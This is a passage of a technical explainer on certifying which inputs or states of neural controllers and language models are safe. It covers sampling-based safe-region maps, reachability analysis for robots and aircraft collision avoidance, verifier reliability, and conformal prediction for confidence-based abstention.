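| Small network 2_20 | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 0.4 s |
| Small network 2_56 | 2 | 251 | 43.7% | 44.5% | 0.3 s |
| Robot navigation 1 | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% | 60.6 s |
| Robot navigation 2 | 22 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |
| Robot navigation 3 | 22 | 845 | 53.0% | 55.9% | 75.5 s |
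| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% | 26.9 s |
| ACAS Xu 3.3 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.4 s |

An ordinary verification query would return "unsafe" for both small networks, although 79.1% of the first one's input space is safe and only 44.5% of the second's. ε-ProVe certified 78.5% and 43.7% as safe. Exact enumeration took 234 and 196 minutes, tens of thousands of times as long as ε-ProVe. The certified volume is always a little too low because some safe points lie in boxes that the method has not classified when it stops.

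If a network is safe across its whole input space, the map is a single box and is no more informative than a verdict. An evaluator who expects this should start by asking the ordinary question of whether the whole space is safe, and a proof is then preferable to a statistical bound. The researchers used a conventional verifier to confirm the two 100% results in the table.

For the 32 ACAS Xu networks in the study that violate the property on distant, slower aircraft, the certified volume ranges from 95.2% to 99.6%, and each map took less than half a minute. Random sampling is enough to rank these networks, because running a million points takes about half a second and, for a network that fails on 2% of the space, estimates the failing share to within about 0.03 percentage points. Mapping takes longer but also locates the safe boxes, which an operator could store in a lookup table or use to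 build a shield that blocks unsafe actions.

### What a "safe" box may still contain

With R = 99.5%, up to 0.5% of a box labelled safe may be unsafe. To measure how much was unsafe in practice, Marzari and colleagues ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes labelled safe for a third small network. It found no violations in 250 of them and unsafe shares of 0.031% and 0.049% in the other two. (The paper's supplement gives the permitted share as 0.05%, but for R = 99.5% it is 0.5%.) This is reassuring about one network with two inputs, but the exact counter is too slow to repeat the check on the robot networks.

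When there are many inputs, an unsafe region that fills only half a percent of the input space can also cover most of each input's range. In a square, a corner with 0.5% of the area reaches 7% of the way along each side. In a 22-dimensional box, a corner with the same share of the volume reaches 79% of the way along each side, because 0.79²² is about 0.005. The robot's sensor readings could therefore fall in the unsafe corner without any single reading being unusual.

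The method also comes with a guarantee about coverage, meaning how much of the truly safe region the map includes. Imagine a grid with spacing ε laid over the space, and suppose that the safe region consists of boxes at least k grid steps wide in every direction. A box that doesn't line up with the grid may lose up to one step at each end, which leaves at least k − 2 steps out of k. Over d dimensions, the map therefore includes at least this fraction of the safe region:

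((k − 2)/k)ᵈ

For k = 10, the fraction is 0.64 with two inputs, 0.33 with five and about 0.007 with 22. A guarantee of finding at least 0.7% of the safe region is of little use to the robot's operator. With 22 inputs, the safe boxes would have to be about 100 grid steps wide for the fraction to reach 0.64.

Even this guarantee requires R > 1 − εᵈ. If a large unsafe box contains a small safe pocket and all n samples miss it, ε-ProVe labels the whole box unsafe and never examines it again. To rule this out, the permitted error, 1 − R, must be smaller than the volume of the smallest pocket, εᵈ. If ε is a tenth of each input's range, R must exceed 99% for two inputs, which is easy to achieve. For five inputs, R must exceed 99.999%, which takes about 690,000 samples per box. For 22 inputs, each box needs about 7 × 10²² samples.

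The experiments do not meet this condition. Eighteen halvings reduce a box to about four millionths of the space, so R would have to exceed 99.9996%, but the researchers used 99.5%. The evidence for good coverage is therefore the comparison with the reference values, where the shortfall averaged 1.3% and reached 5.3% for one of the robot networks. A missed pocket makes the map less useful, but it doesn't harm anyone relying on the "safe" labels, because their guarantee doesn't depend on ε or on the number of inputs.

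### PREMAP: a map with proofs and gaps

The alternative is to accept that the proof won't cover some inputs and prove the rest safe. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) computes the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs, called the preimage of those outputs. If the outputs are the safe ones, their preimage is the safe region.

PREMAP uses the straight-line bounds to find which part of a box is safe, whereas a conventional verifier uses them to find the worst output over the whole box and fails if that output is unsafe. PREMAP keeps the bound as a formula in the inputs, a·x + b, which is never higher than the true value of y* within the box. It then certifies the part of the box where a·x + b ≥ 0, since y* cannot be negative there. If there are several conditions on the output, it certifies the part where all the corresponding bounds are at least zero. The certified region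 is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, which can follow a slanted boundary better than a box can.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that assigns vehicles to four parking lots according to their position. Within the first lot, where both coordinates run from 0 to 1, the network's preference for lot 1 over lot 2 is at least

−3.79x₁ + x₂ + 2.65.

At the centre of the lot, (0.5, 0.5), the bound is about 1.26, so the network certainly ranks lot 1 above lot 2. At (0.9, 0.5) the bound is about −0.26, so the point's status remains unknown even if the network gets it right. The program then splits the region where it estimates it is missing the most volume, computes tighter bounds for both parts, and repeats. Every intermediate result is valid, so the user can stop at any time and keep the current map.

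PREMAP can also compute an outer shape that is guaranteed to contain every safe point, so any point outside it is certified unsafe. With both shapes, a report can label points within the inner shape safe, points beyond the outer shape unsafe, and points in between unknown. The proofs apply to individual points, however. PREMAP estimates volumes by random sampling, so a statement such as "the map covers 90% of the safe region" is usually an estimate, even when the map itself is proved.

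*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduces RF-ProVe and compares it with both methods. RF-ProVe trains a set of decision trees on 20,000 random points, takes the boxes in which every training point passes, and tests most of these boxes with fresh samples. The comparison used four tasks: aircraft collision avoidance (VCAS), balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and steering an aircraft back into formation. In each task, the aim was to cover a target share of the region where a network makes a particular choice.

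| Task | Target | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90% | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 75% | 75.5% in 32 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| Spacecraft landing | 75% | 75.1% in 85 s | 76.5% in 12 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Aircraft formation | 90% | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

PREMAP's maps contained no errors, while up to 0.5% of the volume in the other maps was wrong. Its proofs took 7 to 20 times as much computing time as ε-ProVe on the first three tasks. On the fourth, PREMAP missed the target after producing 1,002 pieces, and ε-ProVe missed it after running into memory problems at 4,929 boxes. RF-ProVe reached the target with 136 boxes. An exact method completed only the VCAS task, which took 1 hour 45 minutes.

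The comparison also shows why evaluators should not certify a box with the same data they used to draw it. When the researchers accepted RF-ProVe's boxes without testing them on fresh samples, the error in the spacecraft and formation tasks rose from 0.3% to about 3.5%, because the decision trees had drawn the boxes around points that happened to pass. RF-ProVe still skips the fresh test for any box that already contains enough training points, although Wilks's bound assumes that the samples played no part in choosing the box.

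An error of 0.3% may be acceptable if the inputs arise from ordinary operation and none is much more likely than the others. If an opponent can choose the inputs, evaluators need a proof.

### Errors in the proofs themselves

Verifiers have bugs, so a region they report as proven safe may not be. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe test queries that each contain a deliberately planted, hard-to-find counterexample, so a verifier that answers "safe" probably has a bug. Such tests are becoming more important as AI does more of the programming. Vibecheck, which took second place in the 2026 competition, was built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

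Rounding is harder to deal with. Many proofs concern exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions only approximately. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its conditions exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets its points, but the judges do not penalise a tool that answered "safe". The organisers acknowledge that points very close to the boundary may still fall on either side of it, depending on the details of the computation. Evaluators can allow for this by requiring a margin, for example by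 certifying that the robot stops 55 centimetres from a person when the safety property requires 50.

### How large a network the methods can handle

The competition gives an idea of the sizes that researchers consider worth attempting. The following networks were among the tests in both 2025 and 2026:

| Test | Parameters | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
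| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators for driving scenes | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The largest network here has 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. Each query about it covers at most small changes to one photograph, and some let only a single pixel vary. Most of the networks with queries that cover their whole working range are tiny, like those of ACAS Xu.

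For images, a map of the whole input space would not make much sense, because almost all of that space is meaningless noise. The queries on vision transformers allow every colour value of a small picture to change by up to 1/255 of its range. The resulting box around each picture fills less than one part in 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ of the space of all pictures. Evaluators can certify such boxes around particular pictures, but the certified volume will be practically zero however good the network is.

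OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as VGG16. Language models are also transformers, which are harder to verify than other networks of the same size. Marzari and colleagues call verifying them an open problem. Attention, the operation by which a transformer relates the parts of its input to one another, is curved rather than made of straight pieces, so it needs looser bounds. The input can also have any length, whereas a box has a fixed number of sides. Kaulen and colleagues report that the makers of the competition's vision transformers had to reduce them to two or three layers and replace one of the standard components to make them verifiable. The resulting models classify only about 60% of pictures correctly.

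A query also needs a precise condition on the output, such as "y* ≥ 0", but nobody has a formula for whether a paragraph would help someone build a weapon. Evaluators could use a second network to classify the paragraph, but the proof would then establish only that the second network classifies it as safe.

The test in the competition that comes closest to a proof about language is safeNLP. It uses two small classifiers, one that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot and one that deals with medical questions. The makers rephrased each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains them all. The tools then try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. A successful proof covers infinitely many points, including many that correspond to no sentence. But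 a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers. The makers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger systems, where a proof about the filter would still be useful.

The sampling bound behind ε-ProVe applies to networks of any size because it does not depend on the number of parameters. Passing 1,379 cases in a row supports the same statement about ACAS Xu as about the largest language model, provided that evaluators can draw the cases at random from the region they want to certify.

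## Finding the states from which a robot or vehicle stays safe

A proof about a single decision does not show what happens after it. In the earlier query about the warehouse robot, a person stands two to four metres ahead and the robot drives at one to two metres per second. Suppose a verifier proves that the network brakes everywhere in this box, and that braking slows the robot by one metre per second every second. The robot then needs two metres to stop from two metres per second. If the person is two metres away, the robot still hits them, even though the network takes the best action available.

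Actions that are harmless one at a time can also add up to an accident. A robot that drifts two centimetres to the left every second will hit the shelving within a few minutes.

Each command changes the robot's position and speed, which become the network's next input. Engineers call this a closed loop. To evaluate it, they need to know which states keep the system safe over time when it starts from them. A state lists everything that affects the system's future motion, such as its position, heading and speed.

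### Forward and backward reachable sets

The forward reachable set contains every state the system can reach from given starting states within a given time. Suppose the robot starts three to four metres from the person, at one to two metres per second, and brakes. One second later, it is 1.5 to 3.5 metres away and moving at no more than one metre per second. If the forward reachable set contains no forbidden states, all the starting states are safe.

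Tools usually store such a set in a simple shape, which may include states that cannot occur. A box with the ranges above contains "3.5 metres away at one metre per second", but no starting state leads there. A proof of safety remains valid because the tool has checked every state that can occur, along with the extra ones. But the number of extra states can grow with every step until the box includes a forbidden state that the robot would never enter, and the result is then unknown.

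The backward reachable set is computed by working back from the forbidden states. It contains every state from which the system will enter one of them within a given time, even under the best possible control. From any state outside the set, the system can stay safe for that long if the controller makes the right choices.

### A value for every starting state

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the backward reachable set by giving each state a number. The safety margin in state x, l(x), is negative if the system is already violating its safety property. The warehouse robot must stay at least half a metre from people, so its margin is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 metres. The value V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts in x and receives the best possible commands. The system can avoid a violation if V(x) is zero or more, but not if it is negative.

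Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the rule for a system that acts in discrete steps:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) },

where u is a command and f(x, u) is the state that follows. The value is therefore either the present margin or the best value that the system can secure with its next command, whichever is lower. A computer can start with V = l everywhere and apply the rule until the numbers stop changing. In continuous time, the rule becomes a partial differential equation. If wind or another driver also influences the motion, engineers can assume that this influence always does the worst it can.

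For a robot driving straight at a person who stands still, the best command is to brake fully, and no computer is necessary. With a distance of d metres, a speed of v metres per second and the brakes described above, the value is

V = d − v²/2 − 0.5.

| Distance | Speed | Stopping distance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m | +2.0 |
| 3 m | 2 m/s | 2.0 m | +0.5 |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 m | +1.0 |
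| 2 m | 2 m/s | 2.0 m | −0.5 |

In the last row, the robot is still two metres from the person, so it has not yet violated a safety constraint, but it is bound to do so.

The sign of V divides the space into safe and unsafe states, so the method produces a map without extra work. In the box from the verification query, V is negative in 3.3% of the area, all of it at speeds above 1.73 metres per second. A verdict on the box would be "unsafe", but the map shows the warehouse manager that a speed limit of 1.7 metres per second would make the entire box safe.

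### What a controller could do and what the deployed one does

A positive value means that some controller could keep the robot safe, but the robot may be using a different one. Suppose the deployed software takes half a second to react. At two metres per second, the robot travels one metre before it starts to brake and two more before it stops. If the person is three metres away, the robot reaches them, even though V is +0.5. With this delay, the speed limit that makes the box safe falls from 1.7 to 1.3 metres per second.

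Control engineers call a set of states control invariant if, from every state in it, some series of commands keeps the system inside forever. They call it forward invariant under a particular controller if that controller keeps the system inside. A region report about a product should base its "safe" labels on forward invariance, because buyers get the controller the maker installed.

A report that includes both maps is also more useful to the maker. At two metres per second, the slow software fails whenever the person is less than 3.5 metres away. Between 2.5 and 3.5 metres, better software would prevent the failure. Below 2.5 metres no software can help, and the maker has to improve the brakes or reduce the speed.

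### From grids to DeepReach

For most systems, nobody can write down a formula for V, so engineers compute it on a grid of states. Wang and colleagues do this for a small car on a race track, using a grid of about 159 million points over five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. The safe region shrinks away from the edges of the track as the car's speed rises.

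The number of grid points, like the number of cells, multiplies with every added variable. With 50 points per variable, nine variables need about two quadrillion points, and storing one number for each would take about eight petabytes. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) put the practical limit at five variables. Wang and colleagues put it at six on ordinary hardware.

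DeepReach, which Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network that estimates V for a given state and time. During training, a program picks random states and times, measures how badly the network's estimates violate the Hamilton–Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the violation. Training needs no examples of safe or unsafe driving. The computation required depends on how complicated the value function is rather than on the number of grid points. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate results for a related method on problems with up to 80 variables.

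The learned map contains errors, however, and DeepReach's training treats errors that overstate safety the same as errors that understate it. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors in a problem with two aircraft and six variables, for which the exact answer could be calculated. DeepReach labelled 1.2% of the unsafe states safe. The paper's own method, which trains the network to err on the cautious side, reduced this to 0.06% but raised the share of safe states labelled unsafe from 0.32% to 0.65%.

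They also flew the aircraft in simulation. Each flight began in a state that the exact calculation had shown to be safe, so a safe response existed in every flight. The learned controller took over whenever the learned value fell to zero. Against an opponent trained to cause collisions, 9.8% of flights with DeepReach ended in a collision, compared with 7.8% for the cautious version and 16% with no safety controller.

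### Checking a learned map by simulation

Lin and Bansal developed a way to check such a map without knowing the exact answer:

1. Take the claimed safe set, which consists of all states whose learned value is above a chosen threshold.
2. Draw N states from it at random.
3. Simulate the system from each of them, using the learned controller.
4. Count the failures, k.
5. Choose a small probability β of being wrong, and find the violation rate ε for which

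Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = β.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true violation rate were ε. Evaluators can then state with confidence 1 − β that at most a fraction ε of the claimed safe set is unsafe.

Suppose that 10,000 simulations produce no failures and the evaluators want 99.9% confidence. With k = 0, only one term of the sum remains:

(1 − ε)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001

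This gives ε = 0.00069, or about 0.07%. It is Wilks's bound again, with R = 1 − ε. If one simulation had failed, ε would be about 0.09%, and with ten failures it would be about 0.24%. (Lin and Bansal prove that conformal prediction, the subject of the next section, leads to the same formula.)

ε-ProVe used a similar bound, but each of its samples was a single output of the network. Here each sample is a whole trajectory, so the result covers what happens after the first action. It also concerns the controller that produced the trajectories, and not merely some controller that might exist. It still depends on an accurate simulator, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

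A check that permits some failures can certify regions that a stricter one would reject. An earlier method by the same researchers required a sample with no failures, so a few bad states could force evaluators to shrink the region drastically. Running more simulations made this worse because it uncovered more bad states. With the new method, evaluators who run more simulations can often certify a larger region at the same level of safety.

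Sometimes a controller can stay safe from more states than its value function identifies. Lin and Bansal trained DeepReach to land a simulated rocket while avoiding no-go zones, but could not certify any region at 99.99%. They then retrained the value function on the outcomes of simulated landings without changing the controller. The certified volume rose from zero to 19% of the space because the new value function separated safe starting states from unsafe ones more accurately.

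### Who chooses between a larger region and a stronger guarantee

Lin and Bansal's main example has three cars that steer to avoid one another. Each car has two position variables and a heading, so there are nine variables in total. By raising or lowering the threshold on the learned value, the researchers could certify a smaller region at a higher level of safety or a larger region at a lower one:

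| Assured level of safety | Certified volume | Violation rate at most |
|---|---|---|
| 99.999% | 0.56 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.974% | 0.81 | 1 in 3,800 |

The paper describes this as a small decrease in safety for a significant increase in volume. That decrease is also a 26-fold rise in the permitted violation rate.

Out of a million encounters spread evenly over the space, the cars would handle 560,000 using the smaller region and have at most about 6 collisions. Using the larger region, they would handle 810,000 and have at most about 211. Whether 250,000 more encounters are worth up to 205 more collisions depends on how bad a collision is and on what happens to the encounters outside the region. If a dispatcher can keep the cars apart, a smaller region only causes delays. But refusing to certify states doesn't protect anyone if the cars will get into them anyway.

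Developers are poorly suited to make this choice alone because a larger region makes their product look more capable, while other people bear most of the risk. A regulator or operator could instead set the allowed violation rate in advance and let the developer find the largest region that meets it. Lin and Bansal follow this order in their later experiments, first setting the safety level at 99.99%.

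A report can also keep the two regions separate. The 99.974% figure is an average over the larger region, and the failures may be concentrated in the outer zone that the developer added. If all the permitted failures lie there, the violation rate in that zone could be as high as 1 in 1,200. An operator who sees both boundaries could allow the cars into the outer zone only when they are empty.

Trying many thresholds and keeping the best result would normally weaken the guarantee, just as labelling many boxes does. Lin and Bansal avoid this problem by setting β to 10⁻¹⁶, so that even after a thousand attempts the probability of a wrong statement is at most one in ten trillion. Evaluators who work at 99.9% confidence lack this margin and should choose the threshold before they draw the sample.

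### A collision-avoidance system that causes collisions

The studies of ACAS Xu in the previous section examined single outputs. For example, one standard property requires the system to order a turn if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the aircraft avoid each other. The prototype's designers used neural networks to compress a very large table of rules by a factor of 1,000. Once a second, one of these networks orders a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn.

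Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. Its sensors are perfect, its own aircraft follows every order instantly, and the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. They then worked backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all the states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart into small pieces.
2. For each piece, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
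3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the networks on them, and keep only the states where the networks would really have given the order that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active.

If the search runs out of earlier states for every piece, no encounter can end in a collision, at least for a version of the system that rounds its inputs in this way. If the search gets back to the starting distance, it has found a possible real collision, which the researchers replay on the original networks.

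The search usually found real collisions in less than a minute. In one, the system's own aircraft is already moving out of the path of the other aircraft, which is approaching from behind, but the system orders a turn that takes it back into that path. Every order in such a sequence may satisfy the properties that people had written for single outputs, because none of those properties describes where the aircraft will be a minute later.

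The failures were not spread evenly, so Bak and Tran looked for conditions under which the system is safe. They suspected that the system's own aircraft was often too slow to get away. When they limited its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that the rounded version was safe. When they used the original networks, they found a collision at 964 feet per second. The system's designers intended it for speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, so the proof covers less than a fifth of that range.

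Bak and Tran also searched for collisions by random simulation. When the two aircraft started at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. Applied to an empty batch, Lin and Bansal's formula gives a violation rate of at most 1 in 217,000, with 99.9% confidence. That bound would be true, but the system would still steer aircraft into each other in specific, reproducible encounters. In 150 million simulated encounters at different altitudes, the system's own aircraft was never flying faster than 343 feet per second when a collision occurred, so a map based on those encounters would have missed the failure at 964 feet per second.

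The prototype's original evaluation compared the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

### Learned robot policies in 2026

Checks of single steps remain common because they take much less computation. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a network to steer a wheeled robot around obstacles. For each state along the robot's routes, they computed every action the network might choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong. They then simulated nine of those actions for one control interval and recorded whether the robot stayed clear of obstacles.

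| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| States that pass the check | 99.1% | 99.2% |
| Runs that reach the goal | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Runs that end in a collision | 1.7% | 8.0% |

The collision rate was almost five times as high on the real robot, but the share of states that passed the check hardly changed. Even in the real runs that ended in a collision, 91% of the states passed. He and colleagues state that their check tests individual time steps and does not prove the closed loop safe. It did help them compare training methods, since the method with the lowest average training cost did not have the most passing states.

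In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) prove results about whole trajectories. Their controllers are decision trees, which choose an action through a series of comparisons such as "is the speed above 0.3?". Each tree therefore divides the state space into boxes with one action per box, and the researchers can follow these boxes forward step by step. Where the proof fails, they retrain the controller from the starting states that led to the failure, then try the proof again.

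One of their tasks is MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The researchers divided the range of starting positions into 16,384 pieces and counted a piece as safe if they could prove that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every point in it. At first, the proofs covered 55.7% of the pieces on average. After up to five rounds of retraining, they covered 99.6% on average, and in 53 of 60 runs they covered every piece. When the researchers retrained from ordinary starting states instead, 46 of 60 runs reached full coverage, so knowing where the controller fails made it easier to repair.

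König and colleagues label every piece without a proof "unsafe", although they acknowledge that the label may be inaccurate because the boxes can include states that never occur. A region report should label such a piece "unknown" until someone finds a real failure in it. The researchers looked for failures and found at least one in 98.6% of the unproved pieces.

Their other task, proving that a controller could safely balance a pole on a moving cart for 200 steps, was harder. Retraining raised the average number of steps proved safe from 64 to at least 93, but the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. The controllers also became worse at balancing the pole over longer periods, and their average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

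High scores were poor evidence of safety in this task. One controller with a nearly perfect average failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states. A test with 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding any failure. That failure rate would be good enough for a toy cart, but if a robot makes millions of trips past people, an evaluator would want to know where such states are.

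All these proofs need a description of how the machine moves. König and colleagues know the equations exactly because their tasks are simulations. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) addresses cases where engineers have only data. One neural network learns how the system moves under its controller. A second learns a value function, and a verifier tries to prove that the system never leaves the region this function marks as safe. The proof holds for the learned model, so evaluators still have to test how closely that model matches the real machine.

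## Certifying answers by the model's confidence

Nobody has equations of motion for a language model, and its inputs have no natural coordinates, so evaluators can rarely compute reachable sets or divide the inputs into boxes. But they can get a confidence score for each answer and define a region as all the inputs on which that score is above a threshold. They can then test a random sample from the region to bound the model's error rate there. The statistics come from a family of methods called conformal prediction.

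### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single best guess with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In the most common version, split conformal prediction, evaluators set aside labelled cases that the model did not see in training, called calibration data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the steps:

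1. Choose a score that is high when the model is badly wrong. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct category.
2. Compute the score for each of the n calibration cases and sort the results from lowest to highest.
3. Choose an error rate α and take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new case, include every category whose score would be q or lower.

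Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort patients' messages into "emergency", "appointment" and "prescription", and accepts an error rate of 20%. For nine past messages, the sorted scores are

0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.35, 0.60, 0.91.

The position is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.60, and the set includes every category that the model gives a probability of at least 0.40. If the model gives a new message 97% for "prescription", the set contains only that category. If it gives 52% for "emergency" and 45% for "appointment", the set contains both, and a nurse should read the message.

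The guarantee follows from ranking the new message's score among those of the nine old messages. If nothing distinguishes the new message from the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. The set contains the correct category whenever its rank is between first and eighth, which has a probability of 8/10. In general, the probability is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

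The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, which *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this requirement, but messages from before and after a flu outbreak do not.

The guarantee holds even if the model is poor. Angelopoulos and Bates note that even a score of random noise gives valid sets, but these are random selections of categories, large enough to contain the right one as often as the guarantee requires. We can therefore learn little about a model from the guarantee without also knowing how large the sets are.

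### The link to the robot checks

The 80% is also an average over all the calibration samples the clinic might have drawn. A sample of only nine messages may be unrepresentative, and there is a 7% chance that the clinic's sets contain the right category less than 60% of the time. With 1,000 messages, the true figure would lie between about 77.5% and 82.5% in 95% of samples.

These numbers also follow from the formula that Lin and Bansal used to check robots by simulation. That formula comes from scenario optimisation, a method in control engineering. Engineers look for the smallest number that is at least as high as the cost in every sampled case, after discarding the k worst cases. If the clinic discards its one worst score, 0.91, the smallest such number is 0.60, which is exactly q. With nine samples, one discarded case and a violation rate of 40%, the formula gives

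0.6⁹ + 9 × 0.4 × 0.6⁸ = 0.07.

Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction always reduces to a scenario problem in this way. A robot's certified volume and a chatbot's certified answers can therefore rely on the same statistics and have the same weaknesses.

### Answering only above a threshold

A chatbot usually gives one answer, so a set of possible answers is of limited use. Selective prediction lets it either give its answer or abstain. Conformal risk control, in the form that matters here, sets the confidence threshold so that the error rate among the answers given stays below a target α. The certified region is

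{x : s(x) ≥ λ},

where s(x) is the confidence score and λ the threshold. Errors can be partial: a model that finds half the names in a document can count as half wrong.

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use "alignment" to mean that an answer agrees with a reference answer. In their method, evaluators fix K candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, they count the calibration questions the model would answer and how many it would get wrong, then compute an upper bound on the true error rate. They choose the threshold at which the model answers the most questions while the bound stays below the target error rate. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable.

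Suppose the clinic also has a chatbot that answers patients' questions and gets 24% of them wrong. The clinic wants at most 10% errors, with 95% confidence, and tests five thresholds on 1,000 questions. For all five bounds to hold together, the clinic allows each one a 1% chance of being wrong. The simplest bound, Hoeffding's, adds √(ln(1/0.01)/(2n)) to the observed error rate, where n is the number of questions answered.

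| Minimum confidence | Answered | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 240 | 24% | 28.8% |
| 0.5 | 800 | 96 | 12% | 17.4% |
| 0.7 | 600 | 30 | 5% | 11.2% |
| 0.8 | 400 | 8 | 2% | 9.6% |
| 0.9 | 200 | 2 | 1% | 11.7% |

Only the threshold of 0.8 passes. The strictest threshold has the lowest observed error but fails because 200 questions are too few for this bound. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial probabilities, is tighter. At a threshold of 0.7, it is about 7.5%, so the clinic can certify 600 answers instead of 400.

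Dong and Shinnou's theorem corrects for testing several thresholds, but their printed algorithm omits the correction and takes its thresholds from the calibration data. Someone who copies the algorithm therefore does not get the theorem's guarantee.

A verdict on this chatbot would be "fail", since 24% is above 10%. The region report shows that the clinic can leave 60% of its questions to the chatbot and give the rest to staff. The clinic can look up the confidence score once a question arrives, but the region is hard to describe in words, so the clinic cannot tell patients in advance which topics the chatbot handles safely.

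### The abstention floor

Some targets are out of reach however clever the method. Let μ be the model's error rate when it answers everything, and let p be the share of inputs it answers under the new rule. Errors among the answered inputs make up at most αp of all inputs. Errors among the others make up at most 1 − p, even if every one of them would have been wrong. Therefore

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

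and rearranging gives

1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

To reduce its error rate from 24% to the target of 10%, the model must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90 = 15.6% of inputs. In the clinic's sample, this minimum means withholding 156 answers, all of them wrong, which leaves 84 errors among 844 answers. The real chatbot abstains on 40%, partly because its confidence is sometimes higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

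Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends calculating this floor before anything else, since it needs only an estimate of μ. The following figures are for a target of 10% and two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model from 2024:

| Task | Error, 3 billion parameters | Floor | Error, 72 billion parameters | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news articles | 42% | 35.6% | 24% | 15.6% |
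| Trivia questions | 55% | 50.0% | 27% | 18.9% |
| Questions from Google searches | 84% | 82.2% | 70% | 66.7% |
| Humanities exam questions | 35% | 27.8% | 17% | 7.8% |
| Filling in structured records | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A better model lowers the floor, but a tighter statistical bound cannot. When μ is below the target, the floor is zero and the certified region may cover the whole space.

The target should depend on how much worse a wrong answer is than passing the question to a nurse. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad for the clinic, the chatbot should answer only when its chance of error is below 1/20, or 5%. Kotte suggests using this ratio as the target. But the target limits the average error rate over all answers, and the least certain answers will be wrong more often than the average. A clinic that wants every answer to be worth its risk needs a target below 5%.

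### How often certification succeeds

Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on eight datasets. The tasks were finding names, answering factual questions, answering exam questions and filling in structured records. Combining models, datasets, up to six confidence scores and four error targets from 5% to 20% gave 716 configurations. For each one, Kotte used 60% of the data for calibration and 40% for testing, and computed certificates at 90% confidence.

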